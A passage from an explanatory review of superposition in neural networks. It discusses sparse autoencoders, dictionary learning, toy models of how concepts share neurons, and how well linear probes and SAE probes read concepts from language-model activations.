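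The concept values in these simulations came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, as in the proof, they couldn't output negative values. Even an encoder that recovered every positive value perfectly and output zero for the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true values. Part of the measured advantage of sparse coding may therefore come from its ability to output negative values rather than from its repeated corrections.

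O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each method, they had a newer language model describe what each of 500 dictionary entries responds to. Predictions based on these descriptions had a median score of 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the one-pass encoder. This suggests that a more complex encoder doesn't necessarily make the results harder to interpret, although nobody knows the true concepts in GPT-2.

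A more expressive encoder still depends on the inputs it was trained on. In the example with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 neurons to the SAE's encoder, and the SAE recovered the concept values almost perfectly on the combinations used in training. It was completely wrong on the held-out pair because it represented every input as one of those training combinations.

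### A label that training ties to the wrong concepts

For their larger experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues drew the entries of W at random from a normal distribution and scaled each row to length 1. In each input, k concepts were active, with values chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. They computed y = Wz without noise and labeled each input by whether z₁ was above 0.5.

The held-out combinations all involve concept 1. With 100 concepts, the data look like this:

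| Inputs | Concept 1 | Other active concepts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Training | active | 2 to 50 |
| Training | inactive | 2 to 100 |
| Held-out test | active | 51 to 100 |

In training, concepts 51 to 100 therefore never occur with a positive label. In the test, concept 1 is always active, and every other active concept comes from this group. The split also allows a shortcut, because the absence of the whole group in training almost always means that concept 1 is active. If ten concepts are active at a time, only about one in 1,900 training inputs without concept 1 also lacks concepts 51 to 100. A readout that relies on this signal gives every test input a negative label. It scores 50%, since concept 1 exceeds 0.5 in half of the test inputs.

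The hand-worked example with three concepts had the same kind of confounding, where concept 3 lowered the probe's score. The larger split is deliberately severe. Held-out combinations in real text would usually mix familiar and unfamiliar partners, so these accuracies don't estimate how often probes fail on ordinary text.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used three main measures:

- *Correlation* (their "mean correlation coefficient") pairs each estimated concept with a true one so that the pairs match as well as possible, and averages the correlations. Its maximum is 1.
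- *Accuracy* is the share of correct labels from a logistic classifier trained on the estimated concept values. Every method gets the same type of classifier.
- *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The score is the value of a single estimated concept.

The linear probe in the comparison had access to the true concept values in training, while the SAEs and DL-FISTA learned from activations alone.

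### More concepts and more data

FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. The activations therefore contain enough information to solve the task, even for unfamiliar combinations. Compressed sensing theory predicts this, since W is random, y = Wz holds exactly, and there are enough neurons. The result doesn't show whether a language model's activations are close enough to weighted sums for the same method to work.

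With a learned dictionary, DL-FISTA beat the linear probe on held-out combinations at up to 500 concepts, with an accuracy of 0.92 against 0.83, but fell behind at larger numbers. At 10,000 concepts, its correlation with the true values dropped to about 0.3 on held-out combinations and was nearly as low on familiar ones, so it failed because of a poor dictionary rather than unfamiliar combinations. The SAEs gave no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any number of concepts.

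Another experiment kept 100 concepts, ten of them active, and 47 neurons, while increasing the number of training inputs from 100 to 100,000. DL-FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to about 0.98 with 1,000. From 1,000 inputs onwards, its accuracy on held-out combinations was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. Correlations for the ReLU and Top-K SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE's correlation fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the number of inputs grew.

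These results suggest that DL-FISTA fails when there are many concepts because it sees too few examples of each. The experiments with different numbers of concepts all used 5,000 training inputs. With ten concepts active per input, each of 10,000 concepts is active in only five inputs on average. The third column of the table below gives this average for several experiments, calculated from the reported settings. The results are from Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

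| Concepts | Training inputs | Inputs in which each concept is active | Result of DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | correlation about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | correlation about 0.98 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 100 | better than the linear probe |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | wrong dictionary directions |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | correlation about 0.3 |

DL-FISTA succeeds in the rows with 100 examples per concept and does poorly in those with ten or fewer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the field needs dictionary learning algorithms that scale better. More data might have been enough, but they increased the data only in the experiments with 100 concepts. A shortage of data doesn't explain the SAEs' poor results, which persisted at 100 concepts even when each concept was active in about 10,000 inputs.

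The comparison with the linear probe also changes with the size of the experiment, for a reason unrelated to dictionaries. The 47 neurons in the experiment with 100 concepts match the formula 2k ln(m/k), rounded up, which gives 139 neurons for 10,000 concepts. Ten concepts are active in both experiments, so each reading has less interference in the larger one. If we use concept 1's own representation vector as the probe and treat interference as normally distributed, the expected accuracy on the held-out inputs is about 80% with 47 neurons and 88% with 139.

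The same calculation helps separate the effects of superposition from those of the split. At 100 concepts, the trained linear probe was right only 68% of the time, below the 80% that concept 1's own vector should reach. Interference causes some of the probe's errors, but at least 12 percentage points come from training on confounded data. A researcher who knew W could avoid these errors with a linear readout.

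### Why the same probe can look useless and accurate

With 10,000 concepts, the linear probe's average correlation with the true concept values fell to 0.07, but its AUC for concept 1 on held-out combinations was still about 0.93. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see this as a warning that a probe can predict a single label well and still fail to recover the concepts.

The low correlation is what the d/m identity from the previous section predicts. With 139 neurons, the best linear readout explains on average 1.39% of a concept's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.12. The probe had only 5,000 training inputs from which to estimate 139 weights per concept. This adds random error with a variance of 139/5,000, or 2.78% of the concept's variance, and lowers the expected correlation to

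0.0139/√(0.0139 + 0.0278) ≈ 0.07.

The probe's AUC is also unsurprising. The test uses only inputs in which concept 1 is active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and interference from the nine other active concepts is typically about 0.15. Given these values, concept 1's own vector should rank a positive input above a negative one about 96% of the time, slightly more often than the trained probe did.

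The two measures thus describe different tasks. The probe works well for determining whether z₁ is high in a text where concept 1 is known to be active, but poorly for listing all active concepts. Using 10,000 probes of this quality with a threshold of 0.5 would produce about six false alarms per input, while only about five of the input's active concepts would truly be above 0.5.

According to the paper's main text, the ratio of neurons to concepts stayed fixed as the number of concepts grew. But the paper's conclusion describes superposition as intensifying, which requires the ratio to fall. The agreement with the reported correlation of 0.07 suggests that the ratio did fall, with 139 neurons for 10,000 concepts.

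### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE's errors can come from its encoder, its dictionary or both. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary of each trained SAE and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If only the encoder is at fault, this swap should bring the results close to those of FISTA with the true dictionary.

For most SAEs, the correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either readout, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary at the sizes where it worked. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output instead of from zero made no difference after 100 rounds, as expected for a convex problem. Changing the penalty λ helped a little. At 5,000 concepts, the best setting raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, still far below the 0.95 reached with the true dictionary.

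Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the dictionaries with W directly. The learned columns had about the right lengths, and correcting the remaining differences in length changed nothing, so the errors were in the directions. At 100 concepts, the average cosine between learned and true directions was above 0.9 for DL-FISTA and as low as 0.33 for the worst SAE. At 5,000 concepts, it was 0.2 to 0.35 for both methods. A random dictionary would do about as well, because in the 125 dimensions that the formula gives for this size, the best match among 5,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.33 with any given true direction.

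They also checked which concepts the encoders marked as active. *Precision* is the share of these that truly are active.

| SAE | Concepts | Marked as active | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5,000 | about 120 | 0.009 |
| JumpReLU | 5,000 | about 300 | 0.005 |
| Top-K | 5,000 | about 10 | 0.03 |
| ReLU and JumpReLU | 100 | about 90 | about 0.1 |
| Top-K | 100 | about 10 | 0.49 |

With ten of 100 concepts active, marking concepts at random would give a precision of 0.1, so the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs selected concepts no better than chance even at the small size. The paper uses precision to measure the encoder, but this works only if the dictionary is roughly right, because the learned directions determine which true concept each output stands for. At 5,000 concepts, errors in the dictionary alone could cause low precision.

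The Top-K SAE at 100 concepts is an exception. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with its dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on held-out combinations. In the experiment with growing amounts of data, the full Top-K SAE never exceeded about 0.45 at 100 concepts. The encoder was the weaker part here, as the precision of 0.49 also suggests. The SAE's dictionary was also a good start for DL-FISTA, which needed five rounds of updates to reach 0.94, compared with about 50 from a random start.

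The paper is inconsistent about the cause. The main text identifies the dictionary as the bottleneck and says that replacing the encoder doesn't meaningfully help. One appendix section identifies the encoder as the cause, because the SAEs' correlations stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 regardless of the number of neurons, and another says that replacing the encoder "consistently" improved the results. One figure caption puts Top-K's cosine above 0.9 at every size, but the text says that this advantage disappears at scale. The text is more plausible, because FISTA with a nearly correct dictionary should have performed almost as well at 5,000 concepts as it did with the true dictionary, and it didn't. The paper also gives the limit for successful dictionary learning as both 500 and 1,000 concepts, and the lowest correlation with the true dictionary as both 0.95 and 0.83.

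The swap test can't fully separate the two causes because it replaces the encoder only after training. An SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, so a weak encoder can produce a bad dictionary, which swapping the encoder later won't fix. Simulations by O'Neill and colleagues support this explanation, since adding a hidden layer to the encoder while keeping the same kind of linear decoder made the learned dictionary about 10% better.

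In an independent experiment, SAEs learned bad dictionaries even though no combinations were held out and data was not scarce. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ReLU SAEs on 256 concepts with random directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time. A typical concept was active in about 8,000 of the 262,144 training inputs. None of 200 training runs recovered the whole dictionary. Depending on the settings, the median cosine between a true direction and its best match was between 0.47 and 0.73, better than the roughly 0.35 for a random dictionary. Training twice as long made almost no difference, nor did using a more common training procedure. Doubling the dictionary to 512 entries helped more than any other change, but even then only 3.6% of the concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.95.

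In these runs, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. They could do this with wrong directions because they used about 75 to 123 dictionary entries at once, and 64 linearly independent directions are enough to build any point in a 64-dimensional space. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence for a correct dictionary unless the number of active entries is also small. Plascencia didn't run classical dictionary learning on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show whether another method would have found the true directions.

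### Encoders that correct themselves

If one pass is too few and FISTA needs hundreds, a small fixed number of rounds may be a good compromise. An older method, LISTA, turns the rounds of FISTA's simpler predecessor into 10 to 20 network layers and learns their weights. MP-SAE does something similar with matching pursuit and learns the dictionary at the same time.

Vompa proposes IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding. It starts with the output f of a Top-K encoder and repeats the update

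f ← TopK(f + ηDᵀ(y − Df)),

where D is the dictionary and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets any negative ones to zero. Each round has its own learned step size η. As in FISTA, the residual corrects all concept values together, and a wrongly selected concept can drop out again. Matching pursuit adds one concept per round, so a user has to know roughly how many are active. In IHT-SAE, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of active concepts.

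Vompa tested these encoders on 1,024 simulated concepts in 128 dimensions, with up to 49 active, and reports that repeated corrections recover active concepts that a linear readout cannot. The combinations were random in both training and test, so the experiment provides little evidence about held-out combinations. A second test used activations from the image model CLIP and the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. The true concepts in these activations are unknown, so Vompa measured how much each model's loss increased when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

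| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: increase in loss | Qwen3-4B: increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both kinds of repeated correction cut the damage by about half or more. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds of IHT-SAE barely helped and sixteen made things worse, while matching pursuit more than halved the loss increase. These differences didn't show up in explained variance, which was about 99.9% for all the encoders on Qwen3-4B. Vompa attributes the result to a few very large concept values in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract before identifying smaller ones. The best algorithm may therefore depend on how the concept values are distributed, and the simulations above cover only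 a few simple distributions.

A readout might find concepts the network can't use, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes why this is also an argument for simple encoders. If recovering a concept takes an iterative solver, one step of the network may be unable to recover it, because a step can apply only a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to simple encoders too strict because a language model's activations result from many layers of computation. Vompa adds that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can provably carry out algorithms like LISTA over several layers. Simulations with a fixed random W can't test whether training leads transformers to do so.

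## Small trained networks and the arrangements they learn

Many of the results so far assume the representation vectors point in random directions. In a real network, training adjusts W to reduce a loss, and the learned arrangement may be easier or harder to read than a random one. To find out, researchers train small networks in which they can inspect every representation vector.

### A network that learns its own projection

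Elhage and colleagues built the network from which most of this work starts. Its input is the list z of concept values itself. Each of the m concepts is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network projects z to d neurons and then tries to reconstruct it:

y = Wz,  ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀy + b).

Here b contains one constant, or *bias*, per concept. Each concept's representation vector also serves as its probe vector. Training minimises the average of

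I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + I_m(z_m − ẑ_m)²,

where the importance I_i sets how much an error in concept i counts.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like

Σ I_i(1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ I_j(w_j·w_i)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different concepts. Representing another concept reduces the first sum, but any overlap increases the second. The best solution gives the d most important concepts perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the inputs are.

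With the ReLU, the solution depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 concepts and five neurons. When all concepts were always active, the network again stored only the five most important ones. As the inputs became sparser, the less important concepts began to share dimensions, and at high sparsity all of them did.

A small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows why. Two binary concepts, each independently active with probability p, share one neuron. Their representation vectors are 1 and −1, so y = z₁ − z₂. The network reads concept 1 as ReLU(y) and concept 2 as ReLU(−y). Both readings are correct unless both concepts are active, which happens with probability p². Then y is 0 and both outputs are 0, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores only concept 1 and always outputs 0 for concept 2 has an expected squared error of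 p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the network instead outputs the average value p for concept 2, its error is p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

In this example the ReLU removes negative interference, but removing positive interference also requires a negative bias. With five equally important, sparse concepts and two neurons, the representation vectors form a regular pentagon. If the vectors have length 1, an active concept adds 0.31 times its value to the readings of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.81 times its value from the other two. A negative bias can push the neighbours' readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them, but it also lowers the active concept's own reading. Longer vectors can partly offset this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a concept with value 1 reads 1 and its neighbours read 0, but a concept with value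 0.5 reads only 0.28, and anything below 0.31 reads 0. The trained networks use a bias closer to zero, which leaves some interference but preserves more of the weak values.

The ReLU makes the reconstructed values more accurate, but it doesn't make concepts easier to detect with a threshold, as Garg and colleagues showed.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how concepts share dimensions when all are equally important and equally sparse, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 concepts and 30 neurons. They measured each concept's share of a dimension as

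D_i = ‖w_i‖²/Σ_j(ŵ_i·w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. A concept that is perpendicular to all others has a share of 1. Over a wide range of sparsity, the concepts formed pairs with opposite vectors, each with a share of 1/2. The other shares clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape. The last column of the table isn't from the paper. It follows from the shapes if concept values can't be negative.

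| Shape | Concepts | Neurons | Share of a dimension | Two active concepts in the same shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | only the difference between their values survives |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | a nonlinear readout recovers both values |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | a nonlinear readout recovers both values |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | some pairs have the same activations as a single third concept |
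| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some pairs have the same activations as another pair |

Different shapes often lie in perpendicular parts of activation space, so a concept receives interference only from the other concepts in its own shape. In a random arrangement, every concept overlaps a little with all the others. With 60 concepts and 30 neurons, a probe's squared overlaps with the other concepts' vectors add up to about 2 if the vectors are random, and to 1 if they form 30 opposite pairs, which is the lowest sum possible on average for vectors of length 1. Each concept in a pair overlaps only with its partner, and that overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes the interference whenever only the partner is active.

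The triangle is the 120-degree arrangement from the geometry section, in which raising all three values by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the best change to leave out of the activations when the concepts are equally important and sparse. Inputs with all three concepts active are the rarest, and they are the only ones that then produce the same activations as sparser inputs.

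The shape also determines whether per-sample sparse inference can improve on the network's own readout. For an opposite pair, the non-negative values with the smallest sum that reproduce y are ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), which the readout also gives when it has no bias. In a triangle with concepts 1 and 2 both at 1, the same readout gives 0.5 for each, while non-negative sparse inference gives the correct values.

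These shapes may be peculiar to this model, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that they are partly "too elegant to be true". According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found one large block of overlapping concepts instead of many small shapes in a quadratic model. In that model, sharing dimensions can be optimal only for concepts whose *kurtosis* exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a concept's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A binary concept that is active in 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 98, so rare concepts easily meet this condition. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the original experiments, also reported that the conditions for superposition look quite different with other activation functions.

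### Does the next layer need a linear representation?

The small networks read every concept in one step because their design allows only one. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar in larger networks. A typical layer applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. If one layer represents a concept linearly, a neuron in the next can select it, so that the concept consistently raises or lowers the neuron's input. The network couldn't do this in a single step if the representation were nonlinear.

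This is a good reason to expect linear access to the concepts that the next layer uses, but the next layer may not use every concept in the activations. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*, which all later layers can read. A concept can therefore stay in the activations for many layers before any layer uses it. For example, a layer of 4,096 neurons could give each of 1,000 concepts its own neuron, so that they can be read exactly, and pack all the others into the remaining 3,096. The worst-case lower bound would then rule out good probes for all the concepts together, but not for the 1,000 that the next layer uses.

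Elhage and colleagues also concede that a network with several layers could store information nonlinearly and unpack it later. They give an example that packs two values x and y between 0 and 1 into one number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is 0.362. The first digit gives x to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give y exactly. A ReLU network can't compute the jumps in this function, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even with Z = 3 and fairly gentle slopes, the reconstruction had a lower squared error than storing just one of the values or their average.

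Elhage and colleagues doubt that large networks use this scheme often. It would need about 36 neurons to pack and unpack just two values, the near-jumps might be hard to learn by gradient descent, and the network would have to unpack the values before computing with them. But these arguments concern how practical the scheme is, and the example uses two values that are always active, a case in which superposition works poorly. They call their view an intuition and list the question as open.

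Reading a concept in superposition can take much less computation than unpacking digits. In the 120-degree example with two active concepts, one intermediate layer can compute the exact value of z₁ for a later layer. The one-step argument therefore makes linear access likely for concepts in immediate use, but it doesn't show that every concept in the activations has a good linear probe.

### Computing with concepts in superposition

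A layer also has to compute new concepts from the ones it receives. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the absolute value of each concept, with values now between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each concept needs two neurons if concepts don't share any. With 100 concepts and 40 neurons, each neuron served a single concept when the inputs were dense, but every neuron served many when each concept was active in only 0.1% of inputs.

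One circuit learned by small networks trained to compute absolute values tolerates strong interference in one direction only. For example, a neuron receives concept A with weight 2 and concept B with weight −1/2, and passes its output on with weight 1/2 to A and 2 to B. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but a false output of 4 for B. A second neuron then pushes B's output far below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. If B is −1 instead, the first neuron gives the correct output of 1 for B and a false output of only 0.25 for A. The network can compute with A and B without first decoding them separately.

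#### Storing is cheaper than computing

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews two theoretical papers from 2024 on how large a network such computation needs. In one, Hänni and colleagues design a layer that computes the AND of every pair of binary concepts, such as "about dogs and in French". They connect each neuron to a random subset of the concepts and give it a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of its concepts are active. To read "dogs and French", they average the neurons connected to both. Other active concepts can activate some of these neurons, but this rarely matters when inputs are sparse.

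If the m input concepts are already in superposition, about √m neurons are enough for a fixed sparsity and error, ignoring logarithmic factors. Such results describe very large m and can be useless at realistic sizes. For example, when each input concept has its own neuron, the formula contains log⁸ m, which is about 25 billion for a million concepts.

Hänni and colleagues also show that some forms of linear representation are too weak to compute with. Two concepts can each meet a weak criterion even when no single layer can make their AND linearly separable. Their constructions keep the error of each reading small and, for computations with many steps, add layers to correct the errors. They argue that, with these layers, a network with about n^(2/3)k² neurons per layer can imitate a sparse circuit that handles n binary values per step, with at most k active at a time, on all but a negligible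 fraction of inputs. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a circuit with a million values fits into fewer than a million neurons per layer only if fewer than ten values are active at a time. The survey describes the argument as a proof sketch.

Adler and Shavit show that computing concepts can require far more neurons than storing them. Suppose a network has N outputs, each the AND of a different pair of concepts, and that for every possible order of these outputs, some setting of the weights must produce it. There are N! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits, so a single d by d layer of 8-bit weights would need d to be at least 1,520. If few of the results are active at once, storing them takes a number of neurons that grows only with log N. For a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, a network with d neurons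 per layer can compute at most on the order of d²/log d such outputs, though its activations could store exponentially many.

This suggests that a layer may hold far fewer concepts than the number of nearly perpendicular directions allows, because the network has to compute each concept somewhere. But the bound applies to networks that we can set to any order, and a particular function can need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues need fewer neurons per AND because they compute the fixed list of all pairs, so the network doesn't have to encode which pairs to use.

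It is less clear whether training finds such efficient solutions. According to the same survey, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse concepts, and its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 concepts perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a linear mixture of the inputs that had been included in the training target. The advantage disappeared without the mixture, although they reported only single training runs.

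Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixture and changed the loss. With squared errors, the network again served only half of the concepts. With the fourth power of the errors, which penalizes large errors much more, it served all 100. Each concept used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 concepts. The outputs were too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The same task can therefore lead to superposition or not, depending on how the loss weighs a few large errors against many small ones.

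A successful probe doesn't show that the network learned to compute the concept. Hänni and colleagues prove that suitable random layers make every pairwise AND linearly readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. A linear probe for "about dogs and in French" could therefore succeed on a layer even if nothing later in the network uses this combination.

### Concepts that occur together

In the experiments described so far, the concepts were active independently of one another. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on groups of concepts that are always active together, though with independent values. If there is room, the network represents the concepts in a group with perpendicular vectors. With two groups of ten concepts and ten neurons, each group formed a nearly perpendicular set, so nearly all the overlap was between concepts from different groups. A linear readout then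 works well on inputs that activate one group but picks up interference when both are active.

When there is less room, concepts from the same group lie side by side, and with still less room they collapse into one direction. Elhage and colleagues observed this with three pairs of concepts and two neurons. All six concepts kept separate directions when each pair was active in at most about 5% of inputs, but all three pairs had collapsed when each was active in 25% to 50%. Concepts that never occur together tend to get opposite vectors.

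A collapsed pair can be easy to read on average. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" each occur in 10% of texts and occur together in 9%. One neuron stores their sum, y = z₁ + z₂. The best linear readout for each concept is y/2, which explains 94% of that concept's variance. If the concepts were independent, a linear readout of one neuron could explain only 50% on average, by the d/m identity from the section on typical inputs.

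But a text with "Christmas" and no "December" has the same activation as one with "December" and no "Christmas". The linear readout gives 0.5 for both concepts in both texts, and no nonlinear readout can tell the texts apart. The network loses the case in which both concepts are active when it gives independent concepts opposite vectors, and the cases in which only one is active when it gives correlated concepts a shared vector. Both arrangements save space by merging inputs that are rare in training, so unusual combinations are the most likely to be lost.

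#### Ten thousand words in a few hundred neurons

Prieto and colleagues studied this with correlations from real text. They consider a set of concepts to be in superposition if each representation vector overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single readout explains at least a share 1 − ε of every concept's variance. A concept in such a set is in *linear superposition* if a linear readout can explain that share of its variance, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear readout can.

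These definitions don't separate concepts that a linear probe can detect from those it can't. For example, suppose two independent concepts have opposite vectors in one neuron, and each is active in 1% of inputs. The ReLU readout explains 99% of each concept's variance and the best linear readout explains 50%, so the concepts are in nonlinear superposition for any ε from about 0.01 to 0.5. Yet the linear rule "y is above 0.5" detects concept 1 as well as the ReLU readout does. Both fail only when both concepts are active, which happens in one input in 10,000.

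For their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each input records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They used 1.6 million such inputs to train the same kind of ReLU network as Elhage and colleagues did.

Related words ended up near one another, and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. "Christmas" lies near "December" and has a higher reading when both appear, but when all the months appear together, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. As in the geometry section, interference helps because a few patterns of co-occurrence account for much of the variation in the data.

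A tight bottleneck and *weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, also favour this kind of solution. In a synthetic test with 12 concepts correlated in a circle, networks with fewer than six neurons learned the circle, while those with six to ten formed opposite pairs. Weight decay matters because filtering out interference with a ReLU requires vectors of about length 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of concepts represented. A solution that keeps only the d main patterns needs a total of just d. In the text experiment, word clusters were distinct with 200 neurons and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them.

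A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month words. In a network with 800 neurons, and with 50% as the required share, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition, and about 5,400 were in neither group.

The count of 522 doesn't show that correlations helped, because each of these words could have its own dimension with 800 neurons. The result for the months is also weaker evidence than it seems, because twelve concepts can meet the definition of linear superposition in a layer with hundreds of neurons if their vectors overlap only slightly.

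The band name "Beatles" is a clearer case. When it was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost nothing. On real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The network had largely learned to infer "Beatles" from the words that usually appear with it.

This explains why errors on unusual combinations are mostly misses. "Christmas" alone gives a reading of only 0.2, and the reading gets closer to 1 only when words such as "December" and "Day" also appear. The network also uses a negative bias to avoid false alarms in December passages that don't mention Christmas, and this bias lowers the reading further when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. A miss by this readout doesn't prove that the activations lack the word. "Beatles" may have a short representation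 vector rather than none, and a method that knows W could perhaps still find it if the activations contain little noise.

When concepts are correlated, a linear readout can work better with more of them active, even though the theorems for independent concepts imply that it should work worse. Prieto and colleagues combined more text into each input, so more words were active at once. Fewer patterns then accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear readout reproduced more of the ReLU network's output. The number of active concepts is a poor guide to a linear readout's average performance unless we also know how those concepts are correlated.

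### From small networks to large ones

The small networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition when concepts are sparse and outnumber the neurons. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. But the experiments can't show that networks represent concepts linearly, because the model's first step, y = Wz, is linear by design.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden neurons, which could have learned a nonlinear representation. Training instead made the biases so high that the neurons stayed in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. This is some evidence that training favours linear representations, but the task was only to copy the input, and the readout still had a single step. Elhage and colleagues suggest a better test, with several layers before and after a very narrow bottleneck.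 Such a network could learn an arrangement that only a nonlinear readout can decode.

Even direct signs of mixing in a large network need careful interpretation. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is consistent with superposition, but such neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept, as in work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) cited in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. There, the random starting weights had assigned several concepts to one neuron, and training did not separate them. Meaningful clusters are also weak evidence that a network stores concepts well, because a representation vector can be in the right region even when the network barely stores the concept. In the Wikipedia experiment, words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed such clusters.

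The small networks suggest that good performance on typical inputs gives little protection when someone searches for the rare inputs that make interference add up. Elhage and colleagues changed inputs slightly in whatever direction hurt the reconstruction most. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of concepts per neuron.

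To get closer to a language model, Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict which words had already appeared in a passage. It also grouped words into clusters and arranged the months in a circle. But this task rewards the network for remembering every word, whereas a language model only has to keep what helps it predict the text that follows.

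## Probes and sparse codes on language models

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers measure how well a readout of the activations predicts human labels of text. If superposition makes many concept boundaries nonlinear, a nonlinear readout should predict these labels better than a linear probe, and a linear probe should do worst on combinations of concepts missing from its training texts. Several studies provide evidence on the first prediction, but the second remains untested on natural text.

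### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide one kind of nonlinear readout. If the entries of an SAE's dictionary match the model's concepts, many labels should depend on only a few entries, so a classifier that uses those entries should need fewer training examples and generalize better to unfamiliar texts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They took the layer 20 activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text and trained on up to 1,024 texts per task.

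For the SAE probes, they passed these activations through SAEs that other researchers had trained. They picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average values differed most between positive and negative texts, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The competing methods worked on the activations directly: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

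For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the best score on validation data and then measured it on separate test data, because reporting the best test score among many methods would reward luck. When SAE probes were among the options, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance when data was scarce or one class was much rarer than the other, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. The main results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

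Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. On 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that letting SAE probes use every token raised the share of tasks on which they beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

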